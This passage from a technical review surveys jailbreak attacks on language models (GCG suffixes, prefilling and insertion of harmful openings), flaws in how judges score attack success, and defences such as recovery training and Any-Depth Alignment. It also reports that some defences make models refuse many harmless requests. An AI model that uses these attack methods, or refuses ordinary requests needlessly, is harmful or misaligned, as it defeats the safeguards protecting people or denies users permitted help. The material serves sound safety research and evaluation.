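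The working method replaces the sum with the probability of one representative answer and requires the input to read naturally. It tries many inputs and stops when an answer passes both a refusal-phrase filter and HarmBench's judge. The strongest version succeeded on an average of 99.71% of requests across 26 open models, with up to 2,500 search iterations per request. A search this long can succeed often even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each of 2,500 independent attempts had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99.3% of requests.

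Another result in the study suggests that the search method contributes to the attack's success. When the attack was transferred to GPT-5 with the target's meaning unchanged, inputs built one token at a time succeeded on 1.67% of requests, while inputs built in chunks of up to four tokens succeeded on 18.67%. Defining the target by its meaning is a useful way to state what an attacker wants, but these experiments don't establish that it works better than an ordinary target when both use the same search and the same judge to decide when to stop.

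## Measuring whether the attack succeeded

Two studies of the same attack on the same model can report very different success rates, partly because they measure different things. A researcher can record the prefix loss, check whether the model wrote the target prefix, check whether it refused, or ask a judge whether the full answer is complete, on topic and realistic. The prefix loss takes the least compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. The judge's verdict comes closest to measuring what the attacker wants, but it is the hardest to get right.

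### Four measurements of the same attacks

Suppose researchers optimise 100 suffixes to make the cooking chatbot write a limerick about the Seine. They decode one answer greedily for each suffix and call a prefix loss low if it is below 0.69. With greedy decoding, a loss that low guarantees that the chatbot writes the target prefix. The numbers are invented.

| What the chatbot does | Trials | Low prefix loss | Prefix written | No refusal | Limerick written |
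|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a limerick and writes it | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Announces a limerick, then gives a recipe | 34 | 30 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Announces a limerick, then declines | 20 | 17 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts straight away with the limerick | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Starts straight away with a recipe | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Apologises and declines | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 66 | 60 | 18 |

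The success rate is 55%, 66%, 60% or 18%, depending on which column is used. A refusal check based on only the first few words would put it at 80%, because it would miss the 20 answers that begin by introducing a limerick but then turn into refusals.

The loss also poorly predicts which suffixes work. Of the 55 suffixes with a low loss, 8 (15%) produce a limerick, compared with 10 (22%) of the other 45. Real models can show a similar gap. When Zhu and colleagues prefilled the target prefix, most answers still failed.

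### Answers that only look successful

Zhu and colleagues sorted failed answers into three categories. A *direct refusal* declines from the start. An *incomplete* answer stops after the opening, or follows it with a disclaimer that withdraws the offer. An *unfaithful* answer continues with something the user didn't ask for, such as a joke or advice about a video game. Under this scheme, the 20 answers that announce a limerick and then decline are incomplete, and the 34 that announce one and give a recipe are unfaithful.

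They then tested three automatic judges on the 800 GCG answers that they had labelled by hand. HarmBench's judge is a Llama-2 model trained for the task, JailbreakBench's is a set of instructions for Llama-3-70B, and the version of StrongREJECT they used is a small Gemma model trained to score answers from 0 to 1. On Gemma-2, the success rate was about 10% according to the human labels, but as high as nearly 40% according to the judges. The answers that the judges wrongly counted as successes were incomplete and unfaithful ones, not direct refusals. For example, StrongREJECT gave a score of 0.93 to the answer that agreed to a violent request and then explained how to plant seeds.

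The researchers suggest that developers built these judges around answers from older models, which mostly either refused outright or complied. HarmBench's judge agreed with the human labels on 93.5% of answers from Llama-2 but only 76.0% of those from Gemma-2. StrongREJECT reached 82.5% on Gemma-2, helped by a cut-off the researchers chose to fit the same 800 labels. The researchers' own judge, whose instructions stress completeness and faithfulness, reached 86.0%.

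Even 86% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If only 10% of the attacks succeeded, a judge that rejected every answer would agree with the human labels 90% of the time. What matters more is how often a judge makes each kind of error. If s is the true success rate, a the share of real successes that the judge accepts and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the reported rate is

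$$r = s\,a + (1-s)\,f$$

If a judge recognises every successful attack but also counts a third of the failed ones as successes, a true success rate of 10% is measured as 40%, while a true rate of 80% is measured as 87%. False positives therefore distort the results most when attacks usually fail, which is when a defence looks strong.

The value of f also depends on how the attacks fail. Suppose a judge rejects every refusal but accepts half of all off-topic answers. An attack that changes 40 of 100 responses from refusals to off-topic recipes would raise the reported success rate by 20 percentage points without producing any more of the requested limericks. Lowering the prefix loss caused a similar shift in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which a lenient judge could count as progress.

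### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

Souly, Lu and colleagues developed StrongREJECT (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024) because many earlier evaluations counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. It consists of a judge and 313 requests that major models refuse. Each request is specific, and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so researchers can check a model's answers. Earlier collections contained vague, unanswerable or repeated requests. In AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues introduced with GCG, 24 of the 520 requests are for the same thing.

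In the main version of the judge, a language model reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is a refusal. It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to between 0 and 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A limerick rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63, while any refusal scores 0. The formula has no separate term for staying on topic, so the two ratings have to account for it. The score of 0.93 for gardening advice came from the smaller version of the judge, which Souly and colleagues had trained to imitate the main one.

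To test the judges, five paid raters scored answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks. The human score for each of the 1,361 answers is the median of their ratings. All scores run from 0 to 1. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the human raters' ranking.

| Judge | Average overestimate | Average size of error | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
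| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| HarmBench | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, main version | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small version | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Searching for refusal phrases inflated the scores and tended to rank the jailbreaks in reverse order, so a crude test may not be good enough for comparing attacks. HarmBench's judge almost never overestimated success here, although it had trouble with Gemma-2's answers. A judge's error rate may be quite different for another model or attack.

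### The model behind the judge

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*) tested different language models as the judge while keeping the judging instructions the same. They attacked Qwen2-7B-Instruct with I-GCG, a variant of GCG, and asked the judge one yes-or-no question about each answer. The success rate was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. They reran the attack for each judge, so some of the difference may come from the attack itself.

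StrongREJECT's instructions narrowed the range to between 22% and 50%, but the scores also depend on which model judges the answers. When Davis and colleagues used three small models to judge answers that people had labelled as refusals, the average score was about 0.3. A recognised refusal scores 0, so these models must have missed many refusals. In Souly and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini gave answers that people had rated completely harmless an average score of only 0.04.

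In the judge that Davis and colleagues propose, one model reads only the answer and writes the request that it fulfils. A second model compares this reconstruction and several decoys with the original request. If an answer announced a limerick but gave a recipe, the first model would write a request for a recipe, which doesn't match the original request for a limerick. For I-GCG, the method gave success rates between 36% and 48%, a much narrower range, but without human labels for those answers, no one can tell which figure is closest to the truth. On labelled answers, the method almost never mistook a refusal for a success, but it missed many real successes when the answer contained too little to reconstruct the request.

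A judge's design affects how closely it matches human labels, even when the underlying model stays the same. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled datasets, using the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for the five that needed one. JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best, with 92.3% and 95.2% agreement with the human labels. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The developers of JADES also created the first dataset, so their idea of success may have shaped both, but JADES also led on the second dataset.

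A judge can also report a nearly correct success rate while misjudging many individual answers. Mu's second dataset contains 330 answers without refusals, of which 73 were real successes. The figures for JailbreakBench's judge imply that it found 55 of them, missed 18 and wrongly accepted 30 failures. It would report a success rate of 25.8%, close to the true 22.1%, although more than a third of the answers it accepted were failures. The missed successes and wrongly accepted failures partly offset each other here, but they might not on another set of answers.

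### When the loss predicts success

In Zhu and colleagues' individual GCG attacks, a lower loss hardly improved the chance of success. But when Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the averages of 14 search methods, lower loss was correlated with more success, at 0.90.

Each of those averages covers 180 runs: 15 requests with three random starts each, on four models. The methods ranged from HotFlip, an early technique that did significantly worse than all the others, to PAL, which reached the lowest losses. An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose a weak method makes the chatbot announce a limerick in 10% of runs and a strong one in 90%, and that a limerick follows 20% of the announcements. The weak method then succeeds in 2% of runs and the strong one, which has the lower loss, in 18%. But almost every run of the strong method produces the announcement, so success depends on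 the continuation, which the loss doesn't measure.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured how closely each answer matched the target text. The ranking of methods by this measure agreed even more closely with their ranking by loss, with a correlation of 0.96. Methods that reached a lower loss were evidently better at making the model write the prefix, which fits the example.

The correlation of 0.90 comes from only 14 methods, so a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 0.97. A rank correlation also doesn't depend on how high the success rates are, so it could be perfect even if the methods succeeded only 1%, 2% and 3% of the time. The study measured success with the small version of StrongREJECT, and if that judge counted some off-topic answers as successes, some methods may have received credit for producing the prefix alone.

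### The jailbreak tax

A complete, on-topic answer can still be wrong. Souly and colleagues tested their suspicion that jailbreaks make models less capable by applying 37 jailbreaks to StrongREJECT's requests on a model without refusal training, and to ordinary exam questions on GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. Neither test involved overcoming a refusal, so the jailbreaks themselves must have affected the quality.

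Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of quality when an attack does overcome a refusal. Experts may disagree about the quality of a harmful answer, but a maths problem has a known solution. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless questions on maths or biology, either by instruction or by further training, and then attacked them. If B is the original model's accuracy and U is the attacked model's accuracy on the questions it answers, the tax is

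$$\text{tax} = \frac{B - U}{B}$$

Suppose a model originally solves 90% of problems. After an attack, it answers 80% of them and gets 45% of those answers right. The tax is (90 − 45)/90, or 50%. It excludes questions the model still refuses, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack gets an answer. Overall, the attacker gets a correct solution to 36% of the problems.

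Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks and found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax. On grade-school maths, GCG and an attack in which a language model rewrites the prompt had similar success rates but very different taxes. PAIR, which also rewrites the prompt, lowered accuracy by up to 92%. Filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions lowered accuracy only a little. Cancelling the instruction to refuse did not lower it at all, which shows that the instruction had not damaged the model's ability.

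They also reworded maths problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse them. Two attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. A judge might still rate a fluent solution with a wrong final number as specific and convincing.

Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found the opposite for newer models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Accuracy generally fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning.

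The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding, whereas the attacks that caused the largest losses in the earlier study rewrote the question. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, which makes the measured loss smaller.

GCG suffixes caused almost no loss in performance on any of the models. But the suffixes came from an existing collection, and the models would have answered the questions anyway. The result therefore shows that these suffixes barely affect how well a Claude model answers a science question, but the test didn't measure the quality of answers given after a GCG suffix has overcome a refusal.

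### What a sound report states

A success rate is hard to interpret without the length of the answers. If researchers stop the cooking chatbot right after it announces a limerick, they can't know whether it would have written one. Zhu and colleagues let the models write up to 512 tokens for this reason. Researchers should also report the decoding rule, the number of answers per input, and whether they count an attack as successful based on one particular answer or on at least one of several.

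Trying more attacks per request also raises the measured success. The best single jailbreak that Souly and colleagues tested on GPT-4o had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74. Choosing the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request raised the average to 0.95.

A study should name the judge, the model behind it and any cut-off, and give the judge's error rates on a sample of the study's own answers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) does this for 97 answers that two people had also rated. The main judge agreed with them on 94.8%, and all five of its errors counted a safe answer as a successful attack. The results are therefore likely to overstate the attack's success, which an overall agreement rate would not show.

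The number of operations is the best measure of computation, since running time and step counts can be misleading. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG for 500 steps each, both reached about the same loss, but one took 60 minutes on average and the other 149. The limit on computation can also change how methods rank. When the 14 methods had a thirtieth of their usual computation, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.58 with their ranking at the full amount.

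A study needs enough requests to detect the differences it reports. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate an average score to within about 5 points on a 100-point scale, with 90% confidence in the worst case. By the same calculation, 50 requests give a margin of about 12 points, so a small gain could easily be due to chance.

The report should give separate results for the requests used in the search, new requests, and other models. In Souly and colleagues' tests, two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B.

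Finally, evaluations should report success rates for several numbers of attacker-controlled tokens. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens with the standard target, GCG's success rate on Llama-2 doubled from 13.0% to 26.1%, while on Gemma-2 it did not rise above 11.2%, its rate at 20 tokens. Testing only at 20 tokens would make the two models look about equally robust and miss that Llama-2 resisted the attack partly because the suffix was short.

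## Training models to recover after a bad opening

Refusal training includes few examples of a model stopping after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues therefore wrote training examples, called *safety recovery examples*, in which the answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal.

### Refusals that start partway through

Each example combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The training program places the first k tokens of h after the request, as if the model had already written them, and trains the model to continue with r. Half of the time k is 0, so the refusal comes at the start as usual. Otherwise, the program draws k at random from 1 to 100.

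For the cooking chatbot, a training example might contain a request for a limerick about the Seine, the first line and a half of the limerick, and then, mid-sentence, an apology and an offer to help with dinner.

The loss has two parts:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first part protects safety by scoring only the refusal, so the model is never rewarded for writing the harmful tokens before it. The examples with k = 0 maintain refusals at the first token, and the others teach the model to recover later in the response. The second part keeps the model useful, because without it the model could do well by refusing everything. In this part, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave to it before this training. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2, which gives the harmless answers four times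 the weight of the refusals.

The researchers applied the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat using only 256 harmful requests, in ten passes. If the program drew a new k for each request on every pass, each value from 1 to 100 came up about 13 times. The researchers didn't have the model's original training data, so they could only add recovery examples to a finished model. Including the examples from the start might work better.

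### What recovery training stopped

Qi and colleagues tested prefilling, GCG, and an attack that samples answers under many decoding settings and keeps the most harmful one. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Original model | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
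| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Decoding settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

After the training, prefilling almost stopped working, while GCG's success rate on the HEx-PHI requests fell by half. One likely reason is that the prefilling test closely resembled the training, since both used a plain request followed by fewer than 100 harmful tokens. GCG adds adversarial tokens that the recovery examples never contained, and these can both produce the harmful opening and interfere with the recovery.

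Suppose the retrained cooking chatbot returns to food 97% of the time after announcing a limerick, but only 80% of the time if an adversarial suffix is in the context. A suffix that always produced the announcement would then succeed 20% of the time, compared with 3% for prefilling the announcement.

GCG also had an advantage over the prefilled texts, which were fixed. Qi and colleagues optimised new suffixes against the retrained model, so they could find whatever weaknesses remained. They ran ten searches per model and averaged the best three, which makes the GCG figures closer to a worst case.

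### Protecting the first tokens instead

Recovery training helps less against an attacker who can retrain the model. After further training on 100 harmful examples, the model with recovery training gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests, compared with 88.9% for the original. For this situation, Qi and colleagues proposed a loss that protects the first tokens:

$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

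Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), p_aligned is the model before fine-tuning, and β_t sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The gradient shows how it works. If fine-tuning has made a training token ρ times as likely as it was originally, the loss multiplies that token's usual gradient by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho^{\beta_t}}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, its weight is 0.02 if it is one of the second to fifth tokens, but still 0.89 if it comes later. Training therefore stops changing the probabilities of the early tokens while it continues to change those of later ones.

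This constraint kept the harmful rate at 4.6% in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, and where it is applied matters. When the researchers applied the weak setting to every token, the harmful rate was 86.2%. Applying the strong setting to every token lowered the rate to 0.5%, but the model then learned new tasks less well. After fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems, it solved only 2.1% of them, compared with 37.4% when the constraint was concentrated on the first tokens and 41.7% with no constraint.

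The low harmful rate also depended on raising the learning rate gradually at the start. Without this, the harmful rate was 29.1%. The constraint only helps a company that runs the fine-tuning on its customers' behalf, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune with an ordinary loss.

The two methods address different threats. Fine-tuning can quickly undo the refusals at the start of an answer, so it makes sense to protect those first tokens. An attacker who can't change the weights has to get past the refusal instead, and recovery training makes that less useful.

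### Harmful text further into the answer

Recovery training becomes less effective as the harmful opening gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way by prefilling its response with 500 harmful tokens. It refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the unmodified model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training clearly helped with long openings, but the model still often failed to recover. The researchers argue that deeper training only moves the point of failure and encourages attackers to write longer openings.

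Lyu and colleagues found a problem besides depth. They let an answer begin as a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random position, and had the model continue from there. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. As with prefilling, the attacker must be able to write part of the model's answer.

Their defence trains the model to return to its refusal after such an insertion. For each refusal, the program tries 32 random positions and picks the one where the current model most prefers to continue harmfully. If s is the text up to the end of the insertion, it scores each position by

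$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{n}\log p(h_{\text{next}} \mid s) - \max_j \frac{1}{|r_j|}\log p(r_j \mid s)$$

where h_next is the next n tokens of the harmful answer and the r_j are four short refusals. A high score means that the model finds the harmful text much more likely, per token, than any of the refusals. Training on the highest-scoring position concentrates on the cases where the model is weakest.

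The table compares three kinds of additional training for Llama-2-7B-Chat by attack success rate, with 25 or 100 harmful tokens.

| Training | Insertion, 25 | Insertion, 100 | Prefilling, 25 | Prefilling, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from prefilled openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

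Training on prefilled openings prevented most insertion attacks, but training on insertions prevented many more. Lyu and colleagues always prefilled 50 tokens during training, while Qi and colleagues varied the length, so the comparison doesn't test the original recipe. A model trained at only one length may do worse at others.

Insertion training also lowered GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 HarmBench requests. This is a much larger reduction than Qi and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different requests and evaluations. Lyu and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original model, so their result doesn't show that insertions protect against GCG better than prefilled openings do.

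Results on a newer model are less encouraging. Bach and colleagues evaluated methods for preserving or restoring the safety of Qwen3-8B, using 384 harmful requests with prefilled openings. Attacks succeeded 44.5% of the time with their own method, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% with earlier methods. But attacks on the uncompromised model succeeded 47.4% of the time, so the method did little more than match the model's original protection. It did change how the model recovered, raising the number of safe answers that reasoned explicitly about safety from 9 to 196.

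### Checking or revising the answer as a whole

A developer can also intervene while the model is answering, without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the marker for a new assistant turn in the middle of an answer brings back refusals, and they used this to build a defence called *Any-Depth Alignment*. In one version, the program pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and adds the marker to a temporary copy of the answer so far. If the model then refuses within 20 tokens, the program returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

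The other version skips the trial continuation and applies a linear classifier to the model's activations at the marker. It detected nearly all harmful answers with up to 2,500 prefilled tokens, even in models that rarely refused after the marker. The classifier works at any depth, even where the model wasn't trained to recover, because it evaluates the answer so far each time.

The researchers report almost no needless refusals on ordinary tasks. Asking the model whether its last response was harmful is a simpler check that also worked well on Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens. But it raised needless refusals from 14.0% to 20.6% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

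Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, revise all positions of an answer together. Their method, SEA, starts from a draft and represents it by the raw scores at each position, which it can adjust smoothly. A separate reward model rates the answer. Writing y for the scores, R for the rating and ε for a little random noise, each step is

$$y \leftarrow y + \eta\,\nabla_y\big[\log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \alpha R(x, y)\big] + \varepsilon$$

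The first term keeps the answer likely under the original model p_ref, and the second raises the answer's rating. The paper prints the step with a minus sign, which would lower both terms, but the rating rises in its results. After a set number of steps, the program turns the scores back into text.

On AdvBench, SEA reduced the rate of harmful responses from a one-billion-parameter Llama model without safety training from 66.0% to 5.6%. In a separate test with 50 harmful requests, prefilling never succeeded against the safety-trained version of the model. With so few requests, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%.

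Yuan and colleagues also show that SEA spreads the KL divergence over the whole answer, which they attribute to refusal words becoming more likely. Their example only weakly supports this explanation. At the first position, "However" gained the most probability, rising to about 0.26%. That contributes less than 0.01 to a divergence of around 5, so most of the divergence must have another source. The prefilling test is better evidence of recovery.

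SEA took about 9 seconds per answer on an eight-billion-parameter model, or 6 seconds with fewer steps. Choosing the best of 64 ordinary answers took 7 seconds. Because SEA can still change the first word at the last step, a chatbot using it couldn't show an answer until it was finished.

### Deciding before answering

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before the answer, which gives them a chance to assess the request first. *SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning to reward four things: an explicit safety assessment, no harmful content in the reasoning or the answer, agreement between the two, and useful advice alongside a refusal. It trains on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks at the same time. When the safety gradient g_s would worsen performance on these tasks, whose gradient is g_r, the method removes the conflicting part:

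$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 2), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). To first order, the safety update no longer harms reasoning.

On a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this raised average safety on two tests from 51.7% to 99.0%. It also raised the average rate of needless refusals on three sets of harmless requests from 4.7% to 47.7%. When the training included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, needless refusals dropped to 22.3%, while safety fell only to 96.1%. The gradient correction protects performance on reasoning tasks, but it evidently doesn't prevent overcautious refusals. Average performance on general tasks hardly changed, though one coding score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

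The early part of a response determines much of the rest, and *ShallowDefend* uses this for defence. The model first assesses the user's intent, then writes a label indicating whether it will comply or refuse, and then replies. The main version needs no judge during training because the researchers know whether each training conversation is harmful, so a simple rule can reward the correct label, provided that a reply follows.

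The tests used conversations in which harmful intent emerges over several turns. Average safety rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. In a version that used a judge instead of the rule, removing the decision label reduced safety more than any other change, while removing the assessment had a much smaller effect. An explicit commitment seems to improve safety more than deliberation alone.

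The price is more needless refusals. These are the rates on XSTest before and after each kind of training.

| Training | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Gemma-2-9B | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| *SAVeR²*, without harmless lookalikes | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3% | 42% |
| *SAVeR²*, with harmless lookalikes | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3% | 10% |
| *ShallowDefend*, rule-based reward | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 20.4% |
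| *ShallowDefend*, rule-based reward | Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 26.4% |

The models and evaluations differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Recovery examples plausibly have an advantage, because half of them contain a harmful opening and teach the model to refuse in a situation that rarely arises in harmless conversations. Training a model to judge every request changes how it treats borderline ones. On XSB, another set of harmless requests, both *ShallowDefend* models refused more than half.

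Deciding early whether to refuse also leaves the reply open to prefilling. *ShallowDefend* tested this by forcing models to decide to refuse, then prefilling the start of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a few tokens. The trained Llama model held up better and declined gradually, but with longer openings the trained Qwen3 model was hardly safer than the untrained one. The paper responds that its defence is meant for attackers who control only the user's messages. That assumption is reasonable for a hosted chatbot without prefilling, but not for an open-weight model, where anyone can write part of the reply.

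### Openings that the training did not include

A model may learn to recover from the openings in its training data but still fail on others. Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this in newer models, which seemed protected against common openings but not less common ones.

Recovery training generalises to some extent. In the study by Qi and colleagues, the training and test requests didn't overlap, and the harmful openings came from Llama-2 in training but from GPT-3.5 in the test. Prefilling still almost always failed, but the attack had the same form in training and testing. Lyu and colleagues varied the form on Gemma-2-9B and found that each kind of training worked best against its own attack. With 25 harmful tokens, after training on prefilled openings, prefilling succeeded 7.1% of the time and insertion 13.2%. After training on insertions, prefilling succeeded 13.8% of the time and insertion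 0.3%.

*ShallowDefend* has a similar gap. Its Llama model was safe in 98.8% of conversations built with the attack methods used in training, but in only 58.5% of conversations written by human attackers.

Lyu and colleagues keep searching for the model's worst cases during training, but their search covers positions in a refusal and doesn't rewrite the harmful text. Zhang and colleagues use a classifier to check the answer itself, which avoids the need to anticipate openings, but an attacker can try to deceive the classifier.

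None of the reported tests fully settles how well these defences would withstand an attack designed for them. Qi and colleagues reran GCG on their retrained model, so the suffix was adapted to the defence, but they kept the usual objective. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments, changing only the objective raised the success rate against circuit breakers from 14% to 48%, so GCG's 19.0% success rate against the retrained model is better read as a lower bound. Qi and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks may break their method.

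For Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang and colleagues report that GCG and three other standard attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on average. A search adapted to this defense would also try to keep the classifier from detecting the harm. Against SEA, an adapted search would look for inputs that make the reward model score a harmful answer highly, which prefilling a few tokens isn't meant to do. The main safety tests in *SAVeR²* use direct requests and established jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence of how well a model recovers from reasoning that an attacker has started.

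*ShallowDefend* replays attack conversations written in advance and lists adaptive attackers as an open limitation. Its design also gives attackers an obvious new target, because the model's decision appears in a label that is always in the same place and uses one of a few known words. The researchers partly tested such an attack by forcing the label to indicate that the model would comply. The untrained models became much less safe, while the trained ones remained far safer and often declined anyway. Training had affected the reply as well as the label, so even a defence based on an early decision seems to benefit from some protection later in the answer.
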